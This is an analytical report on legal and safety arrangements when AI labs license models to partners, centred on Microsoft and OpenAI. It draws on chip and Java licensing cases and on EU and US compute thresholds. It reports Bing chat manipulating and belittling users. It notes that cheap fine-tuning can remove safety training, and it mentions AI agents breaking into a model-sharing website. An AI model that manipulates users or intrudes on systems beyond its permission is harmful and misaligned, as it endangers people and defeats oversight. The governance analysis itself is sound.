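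Justice Joyce Kennard, dissenting, pointed out that AMD ended up better off than if Intel had licensed the 80386 as promised, because AMD would have paid royalties under a license. She also objected that the arbitrator had ordered a remedy no court could have ordered, and warned that businesses would hesitate to agree to arbitration. The majority answered that companies can explicitly limit an arbitrator's powers in the contract.

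The equivalent dispute in an AI partnership would be over a lab withholding know-how, as Microsoft reportedly accused OpenAI of doing with its o1 model in 2024. To show that OpenAI had acted as Intel did, Microsoft would need evidence that OpenAI had decided to stop sharing its methods while pretending otherwise. Late or thin documentation would not be enough by itself.

Suppose it had such evidence, and the contract sent the dispute to an arbitrator with equally broad powers under California law. If OpenAI had withheld its methods for two years, the arbitrator could extend Microsoft's research rights from the end of 2030 to the end of 2032, and could also bar OpenAI from suing over a model Microsoft had built in the meantime.

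But AMD never received Intel's designs for the 80386, and its licence only protected a chip it had built itself. A similar award would help Microsoft keep selling its own reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, but would not reveal how OpenAI trained o1. A partner that suspects a lab of withholding information should therefore start work on an alternative early, which AMD did not do.

### Sun v. Microsoft: the right to modify

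Sun Microsystems created the programming language Java so that a program written once would run on any operating system. In March 1996 it licensed Java to Microsoft, whose main business was selling its own operating system. Microsoft agreed to pay $3.75 million a year for the right to copy, modify and distribute the technology. A separate section of the contract required Microsoft's versions to remain compatible with Sun's, and Sun would check this with a set of mostly automated tests.

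Microsoft added two keywords and three other instructions that made it easier to write Java programs for Windows. Programs that used them could fail Sun's tests. Microsoft also left out a new Sun component, the Java Native Interface, which connects Java programs to code written for a particular system. Sun sued in October 1997. A year later, a court barred Microsoft from distributing Windows with Java unless it supported that interface.

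In *Sun Microsystems, Inc. v. Microsoft Corporation* (1999), the Ninth Circuit agreed with the trial judge that Microsoft had probably violated the contract. Microsoft argued that the new component hadn't existed when it signed, but the court found that the contract probably covered it because Sun could modify its interface while the agreement lasted. The court still lifted the injunction because the trial judge had not decided whether Microsoft had infringed Sun's copyright or only breached the contract.

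The distinction is easier to see in a simpler licence. Suppose a cinema chain has a licence to show a film in France and promises to send the studio a monthly sales report. If the chain shows the film in Spain, it infringes the copyright because its licence doesn't cover Spain. If it shows the film in France but sends no reports, it only breaches the contract, because it still has permission for every screening.

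Sun wanted the case to be about infringement because courts then presumed that copyright infringement caused irreparable harm, which made it much easier to stop Microsoft at once. (Federal courts have largely abandoned that presumption since the Supreme Court decided eBay v. MercExchange in 2006.) An infringement claim also allowed Sun to avoid the contract's limits on its remedies. For an ordinary breach, Microsoft had 30 days to fix the problem, after which Sun could only claim money. Even for a deliberate breach of the compatibility terms by a senior manager, Microsoft had a year to fix the problem before Sun could end the licence.

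The case went back to the trial judge, Ronald Whyte, who found in January 2000 that Sun had not shown that compatibility was a limit on the licence (*Sun Microsystems, Inc. v. Microsoft Corp.*, N.D. Cal. 2000). The clauses that let Microsoft modify and distribute Java didn't mention compatibility, but Microsoft's licence to use Sun's "Java Compatible" logo applied only to products that had passed the tests, so the companies knew how to write such a condition. The judge added that the 30-day and one-year periods would have been nearly worthless to Microsoft if Sun could sue for infringement on the first day.

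The judge still reinstated the order on the ground of unfair competition, Directions on Microsoft (2000) reported. Microsoft had to support some features of Sun's Java and warn programmers when they used Microsoft's own additions. The companies settled in 2001. Microsoft paid $20 million for its past use of Java and gave up the logo, according to Pinsent Masons' *Sun and Microsoft settle their dispute over Java*. The payment was only slightly more than the $18.75 million that five years of licence fees would have cost.

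The same choice arises when a lab lets a partner fine-tune its model. Compare two ways of writing a safety term:

- The partner may modify and use the model. In another section, the partner promises to test each modified version for dangerous behaviour.
- The partner may use a modified version only if that version has passed the lab's tests.

Under the first wording, a partner that skips the tests breaks a promise and may have time to correct the mistake. Under the second, it has no permission to use the modified model, so a lab that cares about the tests should insist on the second.

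Microsoft and OpenAI have published too little to show whether the "appropriate safety guardrails" on models developed after AGI are a condition of the licence or a separate promise. The compute thresholds on Microsoft's own AGI work sound more like a condition, because the October 2025 announcement makes Microsoft's models "subject to" them. Judge Whyte noticed that such words were missing from Microsoft's main licence to Java. But the announcement only paraphrases the contract, and a court would interpret the contract itself.

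The Java agreement also covered what happens to modified versions when the licence ends, which Microsoft and OpenAI have not publicly addressed. If Sun terminated the licence for a deliberate breach, Microsoft could keep selling products that were already on the market or in public testing, any it released within the next six months, and the successors to all of these. In exchange, the products had to keep passing the tests that were current when the licence ended. A similar clause for Copilot would let Microsoft keep running its fine-tuned models after 2032, though OpenAI would probably want the clause to cover fewer models.

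### Arm v. Qualcomm: a change of owner

Arm designs the basic instructions that most smartphone processors follow. A customer with an architecture licence can design its own processor cores to run those instructions, and pays Arm a royalty. The start-up Nuvia had such a licence and was developing cores for servers when Qualcomm, a much larger chip company, bought it in 2021. Qualcomm had its own architecture licence and planned to use Nuvia's work in laptops and phones.

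Arm argued that Qualcomm needed its consent to use designs developed under Nuvia's licence. It ended that licence and sued in August 2022, demanding that Qualcomm and Nuvia meet what Arm (2022) called a contractual obligation "to destroy certain Nuvia designs". The case was partly about money, because the two licences set different terms. heise's *ARM loses across the board to Qualcomm* explains that Qualcomm's terms applied instead of Nuvia's after the takeover.

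In December 2024 a jury in Delaware found that Qualcomm had not breached Nuvia's licence and that Qualcomm's own licence covered the processors containing Nuvia's technology. The jurors couldn't agree on whether Nuvia had breached its licence, and the judge, Maryellen Noreika, dismissed that remaining claim on September 30, 2025. She also denied Arm a new trial, according to Sbeglia Nin (2025) in *‘Full and final judgment’ reached in Qualcomm vs. Arm case*. Qualcomm's lawyers at Paul, Weiss wrote in *Qualcomm Wins Decisive Post-Trial Victory in High-Profile Licensing Dispute Against Arm* that she found Arm had failed to prove it suffered any harm.

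Arm said it would appeal (Reuters, *Arm plans to appeal final ruling in Qualcomm dispute*, 2025). No decision on the appeal seems to have come out by early December 2026, so the result could still change.

The case suggests that an AI company with a broad licence may be able to buy a smaller company and use what it made under a narrower one. Suppose a start-up fine-tunes an OpenAI model under a licence limited to medical use, and Microsoft buys the start-up. Microsoft could argue that its own licence lets it use the altered model in any of its products. Amazon could not make that argument, because it has no publicly announced licence that is comparable. The verdict doesn't establish that a licence passes to whoever buys the company holding it.

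In the disagreement over Windsurf, the coding start-up whose technology OpenAI wanted to keep from Microsoft, the buyer was the owner of the licensed technology rather than the licensee, as in Arm's case. A contract can deal with both situations by stating whether it covers technology that either side acquires later. It can also let the owner end the licence if a competitor buys the licensee, and specify what happens to anything made under the licence.

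Qualcomm also brought its own suit against Arm, accusing it of withholding software patches and tools for checking that a processor follows Arm's specifications, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm wins architecture breach verdict against Arm but gets just $2*. The suit resembles AMD's complaint about Intel. On October 13, 2026, a federal jury found that Arm had breached Qualcomm's licence and deliberately interfered with Qualcomm's business with Meta. EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Wins Two Claims Against Arm, but Jury Awards Just $2* (2026) reported that the jury rejected Qualcomm's other four claims.

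The $2 is a symbolic sum, like AMD's $1. Tom's Hardware notes that the judge could still suspend Qualcomm's royalty payments to Arm for five years, which would be worth far more. In both cases, the tribunal agreed that the other side had behaved badly but awarded the licensee almost no damages. A partner deprived of training methods would also struggle to win damages, because nobody knows how good its models would have been with them. The contract could avoid this problem by setting the compensation in advance, such as a lower revenue share for every month that the lab is late with its documentation.

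### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

A partner can copy model weights, just as it can copy a chip design or the source code that Sun gave Microsoft, but it can put weights to use sooner. AMD needed years of engineering, and then a factory, to turn what it learned about the 80386 into a product. A partner that has the weights, the inference code and enough computers already has a working product. An order to destroy a model would also be harder to enforce than an order to destroy chip designs. A company can't easily hide a processor that it sells in millions of laptops, but it could keep using a forbidden model inside its own offices, perhaps to train its next model.

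Judges in the older cases could also separate what belonged to each side. In Apple's case, the trial judge worked through groups of features on a screen, and in Sun's, the experts could point to two keywords and three instructions. Fine-tuning often changes millions or billions of weights slightly, and nobody can say how much of a given weight is OpenAI's work and how much is Microsoft's. Some methods keep the partner's changes in a separate, much smaller file, so the two sides' work could be divided. Without such a file, a judge would probably have to let Microsoft keep the whole altered model or make it give up all of it.

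Distillation is closer to reverse engineering, because in both cases a company studies someone else's product to make its own. US law expressly allows a company to take a chip apart and use what it learns in an original design. AMD could therefore have built its chip lawfully without Intel's cooperation, at least if it copied none of Intel's protected work. Congress has passed no such rule for AI models, so a partner that distils a model without permission has a much weaker legal position, although it is unclear how far courts would enforce a lab's ban on distillation.

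Sun's argument depended on copyright, which clearly protects source code. Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably doesn't protect weights. If they are right, a partner that uses weights beyond the limits of its licence does not infringe any copyright in them, however carefully the lab worded the conditions. Careful wording would still help if the lab sued for misuse of a trade secret, because the lab would have to show it never agreed to the disputed use.

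The older contracts also depended on things that outsiders could check:

| Contract | What the companies had to determine | How they could check |
|---|---|---|
| Apple and Microsoft, 1985 | Whether a display was already in Windows 1.0 | By comparing the two screens |
| Intel and AMD, 1982 | How much a chip was worth in the exchange | With a formula based on its size and complexity |
| Sun and Microsoft, 1996 | Whether a version of Java was compatible | With Sun's tests, most of them automated |
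| Microsoft and OpenAI, October 2025 | Whether a system is AGI | By asking an expert panel to apply an unpublished definition |

The first three pairs of companies still ended up in court or arbitration, so a measurable test clearly isn't enough to prevent a dispute, but it does narrow one. Sun and Microsoft had the test results in front of them and argued about whether the contract required Microsoft's compiler to pass the tests in every mode. Microsoft and OpenAI could disagree about what AGI means, how to measure it and whether a particular system qualifies. Since the April 2026 amendment, whether a system counts as AGI probably affects little besides Microsoft's access to research methods.

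AMD's case offers some guidance on what would happen if Microsoft or OpenAI challenged the panel's decision. If the panel counts as an arbitrator and California law applies, a court would not overturn the decision merely because the panel had made a mistake about the facts or the law, so the companies would probably be bound by a bad decision. However, they may have given the panel a narrower role, such as advising on a technical question that a court could review.

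Only the two Ninth Circuit decisions and the California Supreme Court's ruling bind other courts, and only within the issuing court's jurisdiction. Judge Whyte was deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction against Microsoft, and the case never went to trial. The Delaware juries interpreted specific contracts. Lawyers for an AI company would cite all four disputes, but its opponents could usually answer that the contract at issue is worded differently.

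The slow pace of the courts may be the most serious difference. Ten years passed between Intel's decision to keep the 80386 for itself and the final ruling on AMD's licence. Apple lost its appeal six years after it sued, and Arm waited three years for the trial court's judgment. If Microsoft sued in 2028 over withheld research methods, its right to those methods could expire before a judge decided whether OpenAI owed them. Both companies would then care most about what a court ordered in the first few weeks. A lab that runs the model on its own machines could also switch off the partner's access and leave the partner to sue.

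## Bing chat and the joint safety board

Because Microsoft runs its own copies of OpenAI's models, OpenAI has no obvious way to switch off a Microsoft product that it considers unsafe. Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine on February 7, 2023, reportedly against OpenAI's advice. The chatbot used GPT-4, which OpenAI didn't release until March. Microsoft had also tried an early version of the model on users in India before the companies' joint safety board had reviewed the test.

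### What Microsoft released

OpenAI gave Microsoft its next-generation model in the summer of 2022, according to Microsoft. At the launch, neither Nadella nor Altman would confirm that it was GPT-4. Microsoft connected the model to Bing's search results and gave it a long set of hidden instructions that used its internal code name, "Sydney".

Microsoft probably started from a different version of GPT-4 than the one OpenAI later sold. OpenAI had trained its version with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that Bing chat didn't use that version, although it existed when Bing chat launched. This is an outsider's inference, and the companies don't seem to have published which version Microsoft received or how it was trained further. If the inference is right, Microsoft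 could learn little about how Bing would behave from OpenAI's safety tests of its own version.

Bing soon behaved strangely. Fortune (2023) reported that in a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, it told him that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It told another user, who had published its hidden instructions, that its rules were "more important than not harming you".

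Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges and made the chatbot end them when users asked about its feelings. The company explained that long conversations could confuse the model. It later raised the limit to 30 exchanges.

Long conversations are risky even if each answer is fairly reliable. If every answer had a 1% chance of going badly wrong, a user would have about a 5% chance of seeing at least one bad answer over five exchanges, and a 63% chance over 100. The real risk probably rises faster, because the model generates each answer from the whole conversation so far, so one strange reply makes another more likely. Testers who mostly asked short questions could easily have missed the problem.

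### OpenAI's reported warning

In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without further training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. OpenAI was worried about inaccurate or unhinged answers and "suggested Microsoft move slower", according to an article republished by HKCERT, a Hong Kong cybersecurity centre. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* gives much the same account. All three rely on the Journal's report, so none independently confirms it.

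Nadella told Wired that Microsoft had held the chatbot back while it built a "safety harness". He also suggested that some problems appear only when the public uses a product. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, had made the same argument to Axios in February: "You can't build the perfect product in a lab" (quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*).

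This is partly true, since no test team is as varied as a large public. But Microsoft had already tested a Sydney chatbot on the public in India, and users there had complained.

### The board and the test in India

Microsoft (2023) described the joint Deployment Safety Board in an October paper for the British government's AI safety summit. Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on capability levels at which the board would review a model before its first release or its use in a product. Staff from the companies prepared documents for the board on the model's risks, the tests they had run and the safeguards they had added. Microsoft wrote that the board's procedures dated to 2021 and that the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

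The companies don't seem to have published who sits on the board, how it votes or what happens if its members disagree, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's members could block a Microsoft product.

The board didn't review the first public test of GPT-4 in advance. Roose (2024) reported in the New York Times on an account from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI. Kokotajlo said that Microsoft quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft lacked the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

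Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article came out, he said that Microsoft had done more research and that "Bing did run a small flight" mixing in results from an early version of GPT-4. (A flight is a trial on a limited group of users.) He confirmed that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand and said they received approval later. The NZ Herald's copy of the article contains only the denial.

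Microsoft had also given an incomplete account in February 2023, when it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. This was true of the start of the programme but left out the later trial with GPT-4. Fortune (2023) reported around the same time that users in India had apparently seen the same behaviour months before Roose did. In November 2022, one of them posted a conversation on Microsoft's support forum in which Sydney dismissed a threat to report it with "No one will listen to you or believe you."

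That conversation may not have come from GPT-4, because Microsoft was mixing GPT-4's results with those of other models. But even if an older model produced it, Microsoft had a public warning more than two months before the launch about how its chatbot could treat users.

OpenAI's own directors, who sat on a separate board, didn't know either that Microsoft was already testing OpenAI's newest model on the public. They were supposed to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, but *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal's Keach Hagey, says that Altman failed to tell them about the test. In winter 2022 he also told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

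The public learned of the test only because Kokotajlo spoke about it. He had left OpenAI in April 2024 and declined to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed refusing could cost him about $1.7 million in shares. Microsoft's October 2023 paper, published less than a year after the test, presents the joint board as a working safeguard.

### Why the safeguards failed

Microsoft's right to deploy OpenAI's models made both episodes possible. If OpenAI had offered only API access, it could have refused to supply the model for the launch, or seen the strange conversations in its own records and limited their length. But it might not have done either. OpenAI warned Microsoft around the time it accepted a $10 billion investment from the company, so it had a strong reason not to obstruct Microsoft's most important product launch in years.

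Commercial haste explains the timing of the launch better than the licence does. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, and Microsoft launched its chatbot ten weeks later. The Journal reported that some Microsoft employees worried ChatGPT would overshadow Bing. Microsoft's licence didn't require it to launch in February, and with a few more weeks it could have set a limit on conversations before the launch instead of after it. OpenAI was in a hurry too, and its employees have accused it of putting products ahead of safety, so leaving the decision to OpenAI would not necessarily have delayed the release.

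Microsoft tested Bing extensively, according to its October 2023 paper. It first worked with OpenAI to attack the model, then ran many rounds of attacks on Bing itself. Other testers used Bing as ordinary people would, to look for harm that could occur without an attack. The testers either missed the problem with long conversations or didn't consider it serious enough to delay the launch. The complaints from India suggest that Microsoft also failed to use information it already had.

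In the Indian case, unclear authority was probably the main problem. Microsoft's staff may have thought a small trial didn't count as a release and needed no review. The board may also have been less established than Microsoft later suggested. Shaw said "a predecessor" of the board had approved the early 2023 release, although Microsoft's paper dates the board's procedures to 2021. Either way, someone at Microsoft could give users access to GPT-4 before both companies had approved it. A rule against public use of a new model before review would have covered the trial, provided somebody had the power to enforce it.

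### Whether a second reviewer helps

A partner can also make a model safer. Microsoft reviews products separately after the joint board has reviewed the model, and it can add filters and other safeguards that the lab didn't think of. When it hosted Meta's Llama 2, for example, it turned on its own content filter by default. Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) states that its reviews covered every flagship model it added to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells OpenAI's models.

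But a second reviewer reduces risk only if it can stop a release. Suppose each company would mistakenly approve 10% of dangerous releases, and their mistakes are unrelated:

| Rule | Dangerous releases that reach the public |
|---|---|
| One company decides | 10% |
| Both companies must approve | 1% |
| Either company may release alone | 19% |

In practice, the companies' mistakes are related because the companies share test results and both profit from a release. If they always made the same mistakes, all three figures would be 10%. Related mistakes make the second review less useful, but they also reduce the danger of letting either company release alone.

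The Bing launch seems closer to the third rule. If the Journal's report is right, OpenAI did the job of a second reviewer by noticing the danger and saying so, but Microsoft could go ahead anyway. Shaw's statement that a joint body approved the launch makes this less certain. OpenAI's representatives may have approved it despite the company's concerns, or the warning may have come from other people at OpenAI.

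### The policies that apply now

The companies don't appear to have announced that they abolished the joint board, but there is little recent evidence that it still meets. Shaw referred to it in June 2024. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the current version of its policy on the most capable models, mentions neither the board nor OpenAI. Since October 2025, Microsoft has had to apply "appropriate safety guardrails" to OpenAI models developed after AGI, but the companies haven't said whether the board has any part in judging them.

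Microsoft's framework covers five dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy; loss of human control; and manipulation at scale. Microsoft first gives a model general tests of abilities such as reasoning and programming. If the results suggest the model is among the most capable, specialists test it for these dangers. For weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, they rate the risk as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft is still working out how to assess the other two. It may release a model rated high or critical only after safeguards have reduced the risk to medium or low, and senior executives make the final decision.

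The framework mainly covers models that Microsoft develops itself. It also applies to another company's model if Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If Microsoft doesn't know how much computing power the original training used, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

That is a very high threshold for fine-tuning. If OpenAI had trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, Microsoft could use 2 × 10²⁵ to change it before the rule applied. That is almost three times the computing power Microsoft used to train its own reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, before reinforcement learning. Removing a model's safety training takes a tiny fraction of that. The rule covers fine-tuning that could make a model much more capable, but it would almost certainly not cover the kind of changes Microsoft made for Bing.

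The first version, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), was vaguer but possibly broader. It covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as well as any model that Microsoft teams were "optimizing for frontier capabilities", regardless of computing power. A small but effective change to an OpenAI model might have counted.

Microsoft's general rules for AI products fill part of this gap. The company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features before release in the year to June 2026. A new policy on sensitive interactions requires measures against humanlike behaviour and emotional entanglement. That policy would have applied to a chatbot telling a user to leave his wife, behaviour that the framework might not treat as a danger.

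In May 2026, OpenAI published its own *Frontier Governance Framework*, a policy for assessing severe risks from its models. The table shows which policies seem to apply to different Microsoft releases.

| Microsoft releases | OpenAI's framework | Microsoft's framework | Microsoft's general rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unchanged OpenAI model | Yes | Apparently not | Yes |
| An OpenAI model with light fine-tuning | Probably only the original model | No | Yes |
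| An OpenAI model fine-tuned beyond the one-third threshold | Probably only the original model | Yes | Yes |
| Its own model, if frontier AI laws cover it | No | Yes | Yes |

Microsoft therefore seems to rely largely on OpenAI to test unchanged models for the most serious dangers. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which did much of this work. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it still had research leaders for cyber, biological and other risks who reported to its head of safety.

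According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI, a safety committee of the company's nonprofit board can supposedly halt a release. The committee oversees OpenAI's for-profit corporation and its "controlled affiliates", and Microsoft is neither. The committee could presumably stop OpenAI from releasing a new model. But if Microsoft already had the model and wanted to release its own version, OpenAI might only be able to object, as it reportedly did in 2023, unless its contract with Microsoft gives it a stronger right.

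## Who is legally responsible for a model that a partner changes or releases

The European Commission uses the same one-third threshold as Microsoft's safety policy to decide when a company that changes a model becomes legally responsible for it. California's and New York's laws on the most capable models mainly bind the company that trained the model. A partner can therefore alter a licensed model, or release it to millions of people, while most of the legal duties stay with the lab.

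### Providers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as Microsoft's Copilot, and for the general-purpose models inside them. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained using more than 10²³ operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video.

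The duties for a model fall on its provider, the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time as part of a business, even for free. A lab can do this by opening an API, selling the model through a cloud, building it into a chatbot or copying it onto a customer's machines.

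Every provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also document the model. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which roughly means it is capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The provider of such a model must also test for and reduce these risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

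A partner doesn't become the provider of a model merely by selling or hosting it. If OpenAI supplies a model to Microsoft in Europe, OpenAI is the provider of the model, and Microsoft may be the provider of the system it builds around the model. The same is true if OpenAI hands over the model in the United States and Microsoft later sells the system in Europe.

The one exception is that the partner becomes the provider if the lab has clearly ruled out any use of the model in the EU and the partner sells a product containing it there anyway. A lab can therefore use its licence to avoid a model's European duties.

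The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. But the Commission enforces these rules and will follow its own interpretation until a court rejects it.

### The one-third test

A downstream modifier is a company that changes another provider's general-purpose model without acting on that provider's behalf. The Commission treats it as the provider of the changed model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main sign of such a change is that the modifier used more than a third as much compute as the original training.

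Suppose OpenAI trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The line is then:

6 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 = 2 × 10²⁵ operations

A partner that fine-tunes this model with 10²⁴ operations uses a sixtieth of the original amount, which is far below the threshold. This is true even if the fine-tuning removes the model's safety training.

Labs often keep their training compute secret. If the modifier doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The table shows both versions of the test applied to OpenAI's model in the example.

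| Partner's added training | Share of the original | Over the line if it knows the original figure | Over the line if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1.7% | No | No |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 8.3% | No | Yes |
| 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 42% | Yes | Yes |

A partner planning a large round of training therefore has a good reason to ask in its contract for the amount of computing power the lab used to train the original model. With 5 × 10²⁴ operations, the partner becomes a provider only because it doesn't know that amount.

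The guidelines don't specify whether several rounds of training count together. If Microsoft trained the same OpenAI model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations every year, the total would pass 2 × 10²⁵ in the fifth year. The Commission would probably add the rounds up, since otherwise a company could avoid the rule by splitting one large job into several small ones. Microsoft would usually move to a newer model before the total got that high, and the count would start again.

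A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the changed model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the extra safety duties. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the original provider may also have to comply.

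### Why count computing power

A company can estimate its training compute before it starts, so it knows in advance whether the rule will apply. Measuring how much a model's behaviour has changed is slower, and the result depends on which tests the company picks. Using a fraction also treats large and small models alike. Training on the same new data takes ten times as many operations for a model with ten times as many weights, so a fixed threshold would cover minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones.

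The European Commission also argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the model's risks. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and should plan for them. Most modifiers are ordinary businesses, and it would make little sense for a hospital that fine-tuned a model on its records to investigate whether the model could help somebody build a weapon. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

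The obvious objection is that a model's behaviour can change very cheaply. Suppose the model in the example uses 100 billion weights for each token, and a partner fine-tunes it on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each:

6 × 100 billion × 10 million = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations

This is about one three-millionth of the threshold, and researchers have removed the safety training from published models with fewer examples than that. A partner could also become a provider by using 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to teach the model Finnish and contract law, without making it noticeably more dangerous.

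The objection is weaker for capabilities than for safeguards. A short round of fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities that the model already had, which the lab was supposed to assess. But if the partner holds the weights and removes a safeguard, only the partner can restore it, even though the lab has the legal duty to reduce the risk.

The Commission has some room to avoid this result, because the one-third threshold is only an indication. It could argue that removing safety training significantly changes a model's systemic risk, regardless of how much computing power the removal takes. Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, also interprets the guidelines as calling for a case-by-case assessment. However, the Commission's FAQ presents the threshold as decisive, so a company that had relied on it would have a good argument against a fine.

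### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the duties for general-purpose models. The amendments mainly delay the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, many of them until December 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Commission doesn't appear to have revised its guidelines on those who modify models.

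Under one of the amendments, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules, now alone supervises most AI systems built by the same company or corporate group as their model. It would therefore supervise Copilot when the product runs on one of Microsoft's own MAI models. When Copilot runs on an OpenAI model, national authorities would probably supervise the product and the AI Office only the model, because Microsoft is a minority shareholder in OpenAI and the two aren't one group.

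Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models and order providers to reduce risks or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine therefore depends on which company is the provider. It would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in annual turnover and $9 billion for one with $300 billion. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules.

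The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies that develop models or put them on the market, not to businesses that only build a model into a product (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026). In September, a Commission spokesman reminded reporters that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The Commission doesn't seem to have announced any action against a company for modifying somebody else's model.

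### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law is meant to prevent catastrophes, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of 50 or more people or causing $1 billion in damage, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Lawmakers raised that threshold from $100 million while considering the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

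New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after the state rewrote much of it to match California's law. The act defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It doesn't regulate companies that deploy models as a separate class (JD Supra, *From Transparency to Oversight*). California's definition also depends on training. Serving a licensed model therefore doesn't make a company a frontier developer in either state, even if the company is the model's largest distributor.

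The law is harder to apply when a partner trains the model further. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Suppose a lab trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and a partner adds 2 × 10²⁵. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ exceeds the threshold, but neither company exceeded it alone.

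On the simplest reading of the law, the changed model is a frontier model and the partner is its developer. But the statute's definition of a frontier developer refers to computing power that the person itself has used or intends to use. Read that way, the model is over the computing-power threshold but has no frontier developer. This reading fits the wording better, while the simpler one fits the law's purpose. No court seems to have decided between them.

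California's lawmakers could have avoided the problem with a separate rule for fine-tuning, like the one in SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Under that bill, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have created a new covered model, according to the California State Assembly.

### How little computing power Claude needed

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the American threshold. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) cites a clarification from Anthropic that this count includes training after pretraining. A commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, points out that the strongest Claude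 models could still be above the threshold.

A Claude model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations would be a systemic-risk model in Europe but not a frontier model in California or New York. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained another model above the states' threshold, but the duties that apply to each frontier model wouldn't cover the smaller one. The state laws would be even less likely to cover a partner that released or altered the smaller model.

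Since June, Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs of training compute, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the rules had not covered the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a site for sharing AI models, because they relied on 10²⁶ alone. He expects the lower threshold to bring more of Anthropic's models under regulation than most competitors', because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently.

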